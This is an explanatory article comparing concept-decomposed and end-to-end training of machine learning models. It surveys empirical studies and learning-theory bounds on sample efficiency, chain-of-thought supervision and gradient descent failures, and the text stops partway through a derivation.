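# Concept decomposition versus end-to-end training: do intermediate concepts help models learn from less data and generalise?

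## What is being compared

A machine learning model computes an answer from raw data, such as the name of a species from a photograph. Its builders can train it in broadly two ways. In end-to-end training, they show it inputs with the correct final answers and adjust all its parts at once until it gives the right answers. In concept decomposition, they teach it simpler concepts that the answer depends on and have it work out the answer from those. Researchers disagree about whether concept decomposition lets a model learn from fewer examples, and whether it helps the model handle data unlike its training data.

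Take a photograph of a bird. The input, x, is a grid of pixel values and the answer, y, is the species. Between them lie properties that a birdwatcher would use, such as the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked on this task with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. In their notation a function g takes the photograph to the attributes, a function f takes the attributes to a species, and the whole model is

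y = f(g(x)).

An intermediate concept, such as wing colour, is a quantity that is simpler than the final answer and that a model can use, usually with other concepts, to compute it. Concepts can themselves be built from simpler concepts, forming a concept hierarchy. For example, a hooked beak is an arrangement of curves, and a curve is an arrangement of edges.

Every network with more than one layer has the form f(g(x)), since we can cut it at any layer and call the lower part g. The methods differ in whether someone specifies what g should output.

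LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe gradient descent, the standard way of training such a network. The network contains adjustable numbers called weights. For a few photographs at a time, the procedure computes a score for each species, measures the error against the correct species, and works out how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. These slopes make up the gradient. The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Backpropagation, the chain rule of calculus applied from the output back towards the input, computes these slopes for the weights in both g and f. So even if nobody has given g a target, training changes it in whatever direction lowers the error in predicting the species.

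End-to-end training means adjusting all parts of a model together to reduce the error of its final output, with no targets for intermediate steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) formally defines it in this strict sense, with the learner receiving a label only for the final state of each training instance. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) uses the term more loosely and allows auxiliary objectives, so a model that also trains on wing-colour labels could still qualify.

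### The case for each side

The case for end-to-end training starts from the observation that g can learn useful features without anyone specifying them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that when a network reduces only its output error, its internal units come to represent important features of the task. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and then objects, although engineers designed none of these features. If wing colour helps to tell species apart, the gradient should push g towards computing wing colour, or towards a more useful feature that has no name.

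The usual reference for this side is Sutton's (2019) short historical essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs used massive search to defeat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play brought similar success in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that in each case built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually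 win. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such content.

This argument is less directly about data than about computation, which is the scarce resource in Sutton's essay. He grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and the short term may be all that matters to someone who can't get more photographs. Most of his examples also involve knowledge that people wrote into programs by hand, whereas a model that learns wing colour from labelled photographs learns it by gradient descent, like everything else it learns. A defender of Sutton could fairly reply that somebody still had to decide that wing colour was worth learning, and that this decision is the kind of human discovery he wants researchers to stop building in.

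Infants learn early to tell animate from inanimate things, then use the distinction in learning to predict what will happen next. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) give two reasons why a model should also benefit from learning concepts first. The first is that finding the useful concepts in a domain can be a demanding part of learning it, and a learner that already has them can skip that part, like a newcomer to economics who is given the ideas of supply, demand and incentives. The second is that deep networks may need more data to learn more complex functions, for which there is some evidence. If so, learning two simple functions separately should take less data than learning their combination at once. The bird task fits this description fairly well. Telling a red wing from a brown one is easier than telling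 200 species apart, and the step from attributes to species is simple (Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for it). Wing colour also recurs across species, so what a model learns about it from robins should carry over to finches.

Glasmachers also argues that end-to-end training wastes design effort. Engineers divide a problem into parts and design a module for each, such as vision or planning, but then train the whole network in a way that ignores the division. Nothing ensures that each module learns the role its designer intended. He suspects, but does not prove, that the data needed could grow exponentially with the number of interacting modules. Among the advantages he lists for end-to-end training is that every learning step serves the final goal. By contrast, a model trained to predict beak shape may learn details of beaks that are not needed to identify any species.

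Few people hold either position in its pure form. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit scale with dramatic improvements but list deficiencies that they think scale alone cannot remove, including the need for too much labelled data and weak robustness when the data change. Today's large models are also not trained in a single run on a single objective. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe fixed sequences of training recipes that experts found by trial and error, typically a long phase on generic data followed by tuning for an application. These training stages differ from the steps in concept decomposition, where a model might identify a bird's wing colour first and then use it to identify the species.

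### Four routes for concept structure

Concept structure can enter a model through labels, the order of training, the architecture, or steps the model writes out when it runs. In concept supervision, each training photograph of a bird is labelled with the bird's wing colour and beak shape as well as its species. Training order includes staged training, in which the model learns the attributes before the species and then uses them, and curricula, in which it sees examples in a chosen sequence, usually from easy to hard. An architecture can have a layer or module set aside for attributes, regardless of the training targets. A model that writes out steps produces "brown wings, hooked beak" as text before it names the bird, and the text becomes input to the rest of the computation.

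Each of these can occur without the others. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a hierarchical model for visual planning whose several levels of abstraction are trained jointly from scratch in one end-to-end run. Koh and colleagues' standard model has a layer with as many units as there are concepts, but it is trained without concept labels. Their multitask control is trained on the concept labels as an extra target, but it can predict the species without going through the concepts.

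The effect of written steps is the hardest to isolate, because a model usually learns to write them from examples that contain them. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) defines chain-of-thought supervision as showing the learner every intermediate symbol during training, although the test scores only the last one, and studies how much these extra labels help. In experiments, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found on one of its benchmarks that models which write out intermediate outputs need fewer training combinations than models which answer directly, and attributed the difference to the extra information in those outputs. The step-by-step models differ from the direct ones in both their training data and what they do at run time, so this result alone cannot show how much each difference contributed.

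### Three comparisons

Many disagreements in this literature come from comparing different pairs of models. Suppose one bird model trains on species labels alone and another on species and attribute labels. If the second is more accurate, the experiment has measured the value of extra information, which should sometimes be positive. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label for one of N categories carries at most log₂ N bits, which for 200 species is about 7.6 bits, while 112 yes-or-no attributes could in principle carry up to 112 bits. The real figure is much lower. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so their concept labels are a table of species traits and add no information about individual photographs. Treger and Ullman's first experiment also gives one model extra information, since only one of its two networks receives the animate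 or inanimate label.

A different experiment gives both models the same labels and varies how they use them. Koh and colleagues describe three versions. The independent version trains g on photographs and f on the true attributes, separately. The sequential version trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions, including its mistakes. The joint version trains both at once on the species error plus λ times the concept error, with λ chosen by the experimenter. It becomes the standard end-to-end model as λ shrinks to zero and approaches the sequential version as λ grows without limit. All three versions receive the same information, so any difference among them comes from the staging. The multitask control also belongs in this comparison, because if it does as well as the staged models, the benefit comes from the labels rather than from routing predictions through the concepts.

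The remaining comparison keeps the data and labels the same and changes only the order of the training examples, for instance by showing clear close-up photographs before distant blurred ones. Any gain must come from the path gradient descent takes through possible weight settings, because the examples contain no added information.

Experimenters also have to decide what counts as an equal budget. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives a small example, (a·b + c·d) mod 10, which is the last digit of a sum of two products. One network was trained on 160 examples of the full problem. A pipeline of two specialist networks was trained on 80 examples of multiplication and 80 of addition, and it scored much higher on the same 1,000 held-out problems, mostly because its examples covered more of the possible inputs. If all the quantities are single digits, 160 examples are 1.6 per cent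 of the full problem's 10,000 possible inputs, while a multiplication table has only 100 entries. In one run the pipeline scored 97 per cent on problems whose intermediate pair of numbers had appeared in the addition network's training data, and 10 per cent on the others. The addition network had largely memorised its table, so decomposition saved data in this case without making the addition part any better at generalising.

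Counting only examples can also hide differences in cost, since a photograph with 113 labels still counts as one example. Koh and colleagues argue that adding labels to reduce the number of examples needed can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new x-ray may involve an invasive or expensive procedure but a doctor already looking at one can add a few annotations cheaply. Bird photographs are plentiful, so collecting more of them might well be cheaper than adding labels to each.

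### Fewer examples and unfamiliar examples

Sample efficiency concerns how many training examples a method needs. Its formal counterpart is sample complexity, which Hanneke and colleagues write as m(ε, δ). This is the smallest number of randomly drawn examples that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error on a fresh example is at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is the number of photographs needed to be 95 per cent confident that a model misidentifies at most one bird in ten. The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of inputs, so it describes the worst case. Experimenters usually just retrain a model on smaller and smaller portions of one dataset and compare the accuracies.

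Sample efficiency and generalisation are both different from training speed. Glasmachers stacked small identical modules and trained the stack end to end on ten data points that covered every possible input. The number of passes through the data needed to learn the task grew roughly tenfold with each added module. This is a failure of optimisation, but it isn't direct evidence about sample efficiency, because the model was never short of data.

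The formal definition also assumes that test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. Accuracy when they come from a different source is called out-of-distribution generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that this "is not a single problem", because what changes and what stays fixed vary from case to case. Three cases matter most for intermediate concepts.

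The background may change between training and test. For example, every robin in the training set might appear against the sky and every robin in the test set on a grassy plain. Koh and colleagues deliberately built this kind of arrangement. The birds look the same, but a model can no longer use the sky to identify robins. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classifies changed backgrounds as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not.

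The test may contain new entities, such as bird species absent from training. A classifier with 200 outputs cannot name these species, but a model that reports attributes can still describe them, and anyone who supplies a new species' description to f could get its name without retraining g. Some tests of new entities are less demanding. Treger and Ullman test their networks on actors that never appeared in training, but the answer is still "left" or "right".

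The test may instead contain new combinations of familiar parts, such as a bird with red wings and a hooked beak when both features appeared in training but never on the same bird. Handling such cases correctly is called systematic generalisation. Bengio and colleagues think people do this well and networks do not yet do it well enough.

A single test set can mix these cases. In one set-up in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), the training images contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test images contain every pairing of shape and colour. A blue square is a new combination, and it also misleads any model that uses colour as a shortcut for shape. Concept labels would not necessarily prevent this, because a network trained on these images to predict the label "square" can do so perfectly by detecting red.

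## Theory: how many examples intermediate labels save

Learning theory can estimate how many examples intermediate labels save, though the estimate depends on what the learner knows beforehand. The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner starts with a set H of candidate rules that includes the true one and sees random examples from an unknown source. The aim is to bound the sample complexity m(ε, δ), the number of examples needed to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

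If H is finite, a short calculation bounds that number. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are |H| rules in all, so the chance that any bad one fits all the data is at most |H|e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 169 examples are enough.

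Infinite sets of rules need another measure of size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. Hanneke and colleagues recall that the sample complexity of a set of rules with VC dimension D is (D + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor, so even an infinite set can be easy to learn if D is small.

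### One subconcept per lesson

In PAC learning, a rule can require few examples to learn but still be impossible to find in reasonable time. Valiant gave strong evidence that this happens for logical circuits, which combine yes-or-no inputs through many "and" and "or" gates. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, avoided this problem by adding a teacher who breaks the circuit into subconcepts and teaches one per lesson.

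Their example is a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependent. The person must get more than half their support from the taxpayer and must not have filed a joint return. They must also either be the taxpayer's child or parent and have an income below $1,900, or be the taxpayer's child and be under 19 or in college. The rule has seven yes-or-no inputs and splits into seven subconcepts, such as "under 19 or in college", each of which combines two inputs or earlier subconcepts. In each lesson, the teacher shows random people and says only whether that lesson's subconcept holds for them.

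Later lessons build on earlier ones, which the learner may have got slightly wrong. Rivest and Sloan's learner deals with this by keeping every formula that fits a lesson's examples instead of choosing one. The true formula is always among them, so when they all give a person the same label, that label must be right. When they disagree about a person, the learner discards the example if it is training on a later lesson, and answers "I don't know" if it is being tested. It never gives a wrong answer, and with probability at least 1 − δ it abstains on at most a fraction ε of people.

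Rivest and Sloan (1995), in *A formal model of hierarchical concept learning*, published the journal version, and He (2017), in *Hierarchical Concept Learning*, restates its counts. With n inputs and s subconcepts, each lesson has at most

K = 8 × (n + s − 1)(n + s − 2)/2 + 2

candidate formulas. The factor of 8 covers "and" or "or" and the option of negating either part, and the 2 covers "always true" and "always false". For the tax rule, K = 626. The guarantee then calls for (sK/ε)(ln K + ln(2s/δ)) usable examples per lesson, which is about 529,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

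By this count, a learner without a teacher would need fewer examples. There are at most 626⁷ ways to choose the seven formulas, so by the bound for finite sets, 481 examples with only the final label would suffice. Both example counts are loose, since seven yes-or-no inputs have only 128 combinations, and the 481 examples don't guarantee that the learner is never wrong. In this model the teacher saves computation, but may well increase the number of examples needed. Without the lessons, the learner may have to search about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations of formulas, while with them it checks 626 formulas in each lesson, or 4,382 in total.

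Rivest and Sloan also considered having the teacher label every subconcept on every example. They found that this makes learning easy but rejected it as too much extra help. Concept supervision today usually does provide all these labels. For example, each of Koh and colleagues' bird photographs is labelled for all 112 attributes.

### Certifying a system through its parts

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that decomposition can save exponentially many examples when a system must almost never fail. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and had self-driving cars in mind.

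Suppose an accident happens only if T components fail at the same moment, for instance if a car's camera, radar and a third sensor all miss the same vehicle. Write z₁, z₂ and z₃ for these failures. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(accident) = P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₁, z₂).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the failures c-approximately independent if each is at most c times as likely after the earlier ones as it is in general. Replacing each conditional probability by c times the ordinary one gives, for T components,

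P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

The bound also holds with c^(T−1) in place of c^T, because the first factor doesn't need a c. With T = 3, c = 1.1 and failure rates of one in a million, the original bound is 1.331 × 10⁻¹⁸ (the paper gives 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁸).

They then ask how many test examples it takes to verify such a rate. If a component gets through m random examples without failing, their lemma implies with confidence 1 − δ that its failure rate is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m. To bring all three components below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence overall, a tester uses δ = 0.05/3 for each and needs about 16.4 million examples without a failure, which can be the same examples for all three. Testing only whether the whole system fails, with the same lemma, would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ examples, over 500 billion times as many. A better lemma would not help much. A system that fails at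 rate 2ε takes about 1/(2ε) examples on average to show its first failure, so with far fewer examples a tester could not tell it from a system that fails at rate ε.

This saving depends entirely on c. If heavy snow blinds all three sensors in one case out of ten million, each sensor can still have a failure rate of one in a million, but the car fails at least once in ten million cases, about 75 billion times the rate given by the bound. Testing c directly takes roughly as many examples as testing the whole system. The tester would have to measure how often the radar misses a vehicle that the camera has missed, and camera misses occur only once in a million examples. Confirming a rate near one in a million among those misses takes about 10¹² examples, and confirming it for the third sensor, given that both others failed, takes about 10¹⁸.

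The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the parts work, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present it that way. In one of their examples, the events are the detector missing a vehicle and the vehicle being in a dangerous position. They argue that misses should be no more likely for dangerous vehicles, because these are close and easy to see, and because unusual vehicles are more often beside the road than directly ahead. That is plausible on average, but an overturned lorry lying across the lane is both unusual and dangerous.

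The failure rates also multiply because of redundancy, which has little to do with named concepts. Two separately trained end-to-end networks that check each other would benefit in the same way if their failures were nearly independent. But in the bird model y = f(g(x)), an error in either part can make the answer wrong, so failure rates add. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also add failure rates for the full system, which they bound by twice the sum of the modules' failure rates plus the chance that the system fails although every module worked. They assume this last chance is close to zero, giving a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure, but verifying that by testing would again need an enormous sample.

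Their proof covers components that are already built. It shows how a tester can certify a very low failure rate, but not how many examples the components needed in training. They expect training an end-to-end system to take several orders of magnitude more data than validating it, but they do not prove this.

### A saving in linear regression

Koh and colleagues did analyse training, in a simple setting where everything is linear. The input has d numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise of variance σ_C², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². They compared the standard end-to-end model with the independent version of the concept bottleneck model. With many examples, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is

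((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where excess error means error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable.

The ratio follows from a standard regression result: fitting p weights to n examples with noise variance σ² adds about pσ²/n to the error. The standard model fits d weights to data with noise from both the answer and the concepts. If the concept weights have total length one, this adds d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck model, fitting k weights to the noisy answers adds kσ_Y²/n, and learning the concepts adds dσ_C²/n. Dividing the bottleneck model's total by the standard model's gives the formula. Concept labels reduce the error because noise in the answer affects the fit of only k weights instead of d.

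With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1. Since excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the bottleneck model needs a tenth as many examples. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answer (σ_C² = 1), the ratio rises to 0.505 and the bottleneck saves about half the examples. If there are as many concepts as inputs, it saves none.

In the first case, the bottleneck model needs fewer examples than the standard model but slightly more labels: 100 examples with 11 labels each, or 1,100 labels, compared with 1,000 examples with one label each. So the bottleneck model is useful when inputs are hard to obtain and labels are easy to add, as in Koh and colleagues' x-ray argument. The analysis also assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts. If the list leaves out something relevant, the bottleneck model has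 an error that more data cannot remove.

### Long chains of steps

Intermediate labels might be expected to matter most when a computation has many steps. A language model computes in many steps because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats this process as a PAC learning problem. A generator f takes a string of tokens and produces the next token. Starting from a prompt, the same f runs T times, and the last token is the answer. Each training example contains the prompt and either the answer alone (end-to-end) or all T generated tokens (chain-of-thought). In both cases, the learner is tested only on the answer. The theorems assume that f is deterministic and belongs to a known class F, and that the training data contain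 no errors.

If F is finite, the same guarantee holds whether or not the learner sees the intermediate tokens. Each f defines exactly one mapping from prompts to answers, so there are at most |F| such mappings, however long the chain is, and (2/ε)(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) examples suffice in both cases. For a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, |F| is at most 2^16,000, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 222,000 examples.

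Gaps appear for classes with few effective degrees of freedom but a huge or infinite number of members. Suppose F has VC dimension D and the tokens are 0 or 1. Joshi and colleagues proved that end-to-end learning needs at most on the order of D × T examples, and that some classes require that many. For example, with D = 10 and T = 1,000, there is a class on which any end-to-end learner given fewer than 5,000 examples has at least a 0.8 probability of getting at least a quarter of the answers wrong. Roughly, generators in such a class can produce every combination of final answers on D × T prompts, so a learner that has seen fewer than half of those prompts has to guess on the rest and is wrong about half the time.

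With the intermediate tokens visible, the bound falls to about D × log T. A set of m chains contains mT strings, each with its correct next token, and a generator reproduces the chains if and only if it predicts all of these tokens correctly. A class of VC dimension D can label mT fixed strings in at most (mT + 1)^D ways, and the logarithm of this number replaces ln |H| in the finite calculation. The bound therefore depends on T only through its logarithm, and for the same D and T the leading term drops from 10,000 to about 69. This argument does not apply to end-to-end learning because the training data omits the intermediate strings.

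Hanneke and colleagues showed in April 2026 that even the logarithm is unnecessary. For every class of binary generators with finite VC dimension, they proved a bound on the chain-of-thought sample complexity that does not depend on T. The bound does depend on the dual VC dimension, a similar measure with the roles of rules and inputs exchanged. This is about as large as D for linear classifiers, but in general it can be as large as 2^(D+1), or 2,048 when D is 10.

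Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed that extra factor with a simple algorithm. It needs (D + log(1/δ))/ε examples up to a constant, the same as for learning a single step and therefore the best possible. They credit Li (2026) with reaching the optimal rate first, using a method too slow to run. Their algorithm trains several generators on random resamples of the data and picks each token by majority vote. On most prompts, most of the generators are right at each step, though different ones may err at different steps, so the vote picks the correct token each time. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm uses 16 generators. A single generator that fits all the training chains can still need a factor of log T more data. The constant in their proof is above 87,000, so the theorem describes how the need for data grows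 but doesn't help with planning a dataset.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that the sample complexity of end-to-end learning can grow with the chain length T at essentially any rate between constant and linear. The rate must never decrease as T grows, and its value for a long chain must not exceed the sum of its values for two pieces of that chain, but all the usual growth rates satisfy both conditions. Depending on the class, a chain 100 times as long may need the same amount of data, 10 times as much (if the need grows with the square root of T) or 100 times as much. They also proved that no dimension (a single number that comes with a useful bound) can identify in general the classes whose sample complexity grows more slowly than T. Someone with a new task therefore has no general test for whether step labels will save data.

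All these results require the same f at every step, a condition Joshi and colleagues emphasise. In concept decomposition, the steps usually differ. For example, finding wing colour in a photograph and finding a species from its attributes are separate functions. If each of T steps has its own function, even a learner that sees the whole chain needs a number of examples proportional to T, while the end-to-end learner needs at most about D × T × log T. In the worst case, intermediate labels therefore save no more than a logarithmic factor. The large savings come from reusing one function, because the learner can use a label from any step to learn the function it applies at every step.

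### When the steps are random

Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, August 2026) extends the theory to this case. The learner must estimate the probability that the last token is 1, and its error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra logarithmic penalty a forecaster incurs for using the wrong probabilities. A full chain is less informative than in the deterministic case because each token is one random draw and does not reveal the probability behind it.

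They found that end-to-end learning needs at most about M/ε times as many examples as chain-of-thought learning, where M is the number of steps. In symbols,

m_e2e(ε) ≤ C(M/ε)(1 + m_CoT(cε)),

where c and C are fixed constants. The chain-of-thought learner on the right has to reach a somewhat different accuracy, cε, and this detail is essential. At exactly equal accuracy, Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed classes for which the penalty exceeds any chosen multiple of M/ε. Other classes come close to the M/ε penalty even with the adjustment, so the bound cannot improve much in general. For 100 steps and ε = 0.01 the factor is 10,000.

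These classes are artificial, and some are built around a particular accuracy. Doron-Arad and colleagues also analysed a more natural class, in which the probability of the next token is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the last d tokens. For chains of d² steps, chain-of-thought learning needs about d/ε examples and end-to-end learning about d²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, end-to-end learning needs about 100 times as many examples for chains of 10,000 steps, a gap far smaller than the worst case. For finite classes, they again found a single bound proportional to the logarithm of the class size, which holds with or without the intermediate tokens.

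### Choosing which steps to label

Chain-of-thought supervision needs fewer prompts than end-to-end supervision, but more labels for each prompt. With D = 10 and T = 1,000, and ignoring constants, end-to-end learning may take 10,000 prompts with one label each, while chain-of-thought learning takes 10 prompts with 1,000 labels each. Both come to 10,000 labels. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (June 2026) proves that, in its setting, both methods can need a number of labels proportional to T, so the similar totals are not specific to this example.

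The paper avoids this by letting the learner choose which steps to label. The task is to track a machine's state, which updates as the machine reads each symbol of an input, like a running total. The learner can request the state at any step, and each request uses one label. It can therefore split a long problem into short pieces, learn to predict the state at the end of a piece from the state at its start, and chain these predictions together.

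Chaining alone saves no labels, because errors accumulate. To get a long problem of L pieces right three times out of four, the learner's error on each piece must be at most 1/(4L). If each piece is a single step, L equals the number of steps, T, and reaching an error of 1/(4T) takes on the order of dT labels, where d is a version of the VC dimension for more than two possible outputs. Boosting trains a series of mediocre models, each with a focus on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. With boosting, the number of labelled chains needed inside the pieces grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

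Learning pieces of length τ takes roughly dτ labels, and finding the hard cases takes roughly another dT/τ. The sum is smallest when τ is the square root of T. With T = 10,000, the pieces have 100 steps and the count falls from 10,000d to about 200d, ignoring logarithms. Cutting the pieces recursively into smaller ones brings the count down to 2^Õ(√log T), which is below any fixed power of T, such as T^0.01, once T is large enough. Õ omits further logarithmic factors, here in an exponent, so it is hard to say how long a chain must be before the recursive scheme needs fewer labels than the one with square-root pieces.

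The theorem assumes that steps are deterministic, that the same update applies at every step, and that the current state contains everything relevant from the past. Language models can look back over their whole input, so they meet the last condition only if a state can represent a whole block of tokens. The theorem also counts every label equally, however much work it takes to produce, which is another strong assumption. For sums and similar operations, a computer can find the state at step 500 quickly by working on parts in parallel, but a person labelling line 500 of a proof may have to work through the first 499.

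A second theorem in the same paper replaces the labels with a verifier that checks whether a guessed state is right. Given a model that can already solve blocks of B steps with constant probability, it shows that this ability can be extended to length T without waiting exponentially long for the model to solve the full problem by luck. The verifier can also check guesses about shortened versions of a problem, so in effect it checks intermediate states too.

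### Grading steps or only outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Developers can reward each good reasoning step (process supervision) or only the final result (outcome supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under standard assumptions about coverage of the data, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps H. Many had believed that it must need far more. The result also seems to contradict the large gaps above.

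Their method recovers the missing step rewards by regression. It takes recorded sequences of states and actions, each with one total reward, and looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses this rule to fill in step rewards for a second batch of sequences, and passes them to any algorithm that expects process supervision. The filled-in rewards misjudge the value of a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, by at most a constant times

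H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log(|R|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of sequences, |R| is the number of candidate reward rules, and C_sa is the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often any state and action occur together under the policy than in the recorded data.

Jia and colleagues showed that what matters is how well the data cover individual state-action pairs, as measured by C_sa. Earlier reasoning suggested that the data had to cover whole sequences, which is far more demanding. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, the state is just the step number, the recorded actions were chosen at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as it appears in the data, so C_sa is 2. But the policy produces its full sequence 2²⁰ times as often, or about a million.

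Jia and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the results on chains of thought, because the gap that Joshi and colleagues found is linear in T and therefore polynomial. Polynomial factors can still be large. Solving the bound for n gives a term H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps and a billion for 1,000 steps, though this is an upper limit and the number of examples actually needed may be much lower.

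The two kinds of learner also receive different training data. Jia and colleagues' learner receives every state and action and lacks only the grades, whereas an end-to-end learner in Joshi and colleagues' model receives none of the steps. In the bird task, the first is like having attribute descriptions without knowing which are correct, and the second is like having only the species name. Jia and colleagues' theorem therefore supports dropping step-by-step grades, which are costly to collect, but it is not evidence for or against showing a learner worked steps.

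It also assumes that the total reward is the sum of step rewards, that the true reward rule is among the candidates, and that the recorded data cover every state and action that the policies being considered might reach. Coverage is the hardest assumption to satisfy on difficult problems, because a weak model may never reach the useful intermediate states. Jia and colleagues conclude that, when these assumptions hold, any advantage of process supervision in practice probably reflects the limits of current training algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

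## Theory: when gradient descent finds intermediate steps without being told

The bounds so far count examples and assume that the learner can find a rule that fits them. Hanneke and colleagues, for instance, prove how many worked chains are enough, but they don't limit the computation used to find the rule. Gradient descent is more restricted because it can only adjust the weights in small steps that lower the current error. It can fail even when the data fully determine the right rule, but on other tasks it finds useful intermediate steps that nobody has labelled.

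### The product of several slopes

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) introduces a task that makes the failure easy to see. Each 28×28-pixel image contains one straight line with a random position, length and angle. The image's label is +1 if the line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards. An input is k such images, and the answer is the product of their labels, which is +1 when the number of downward lines is even.

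One small image network scores each image, and a combining network computes the answer from the k scores. End-to-end training reduces only the error in the final product, while decomposed training also reduces the image network's error on the slope labels. The architecture and images are the same in both, so any difference comes from the extra labels.

End-to-end training worked for one image and for two, but with three or more it made no progress in 20,000 training steps. The decomposed version reached a good solution at every size tested, with only 2,500 steps. Yet a small network can easily learn to classify slopes, and another can easily learn to multiply three signs if it receives the correct ones. Gülçehre and Bengio had earlier attributed a similar failure to local minima, which are weight settings that no small change improves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead blame the gradient,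 which in their analysis contains very little information about the slopes.

### Why the gradient contains so little information

Their argument is clearest for a simpler task, parity. The input is d random bits, and the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. In their experiments, networks made no progress when d was around 30. The networks had enough data, because each example is a linear equation in the unknown subset (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), and a few more than 30 examples usually determine it. A computer can solve those equations almost instantly.

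Now fix the network's weights w and compute the exact gradient, averaged over all inputs, for every possible target h. The theorem concerns how much these gradients differ:

Var = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)‖².

Here F_h is the error when h is the true target. If Var is tiny, the gradient points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct. For squared error, the gradient is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

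where p is the network's output and g is the derivative of that output with respect to the weights. The target appears only in the last term, which measures how well h correlates with g. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, since they agree on exactly half of all inputs. No single function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones, because the squares of the correlations add up to at most the function's own mean square. Averaged over |H| possible targets, this gives

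Var ≤ G(w)²/|H|,

where G(w)² bounds the mean square size of g. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ subsets, so the denominator is about a billion. The proof makes no assumption about the architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem.

For the line images, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analysed an idealised version in which each image is a list of d random normal numbers and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. They proved that

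Var ≤ G(w)² × O(√(k log d / d))^k.

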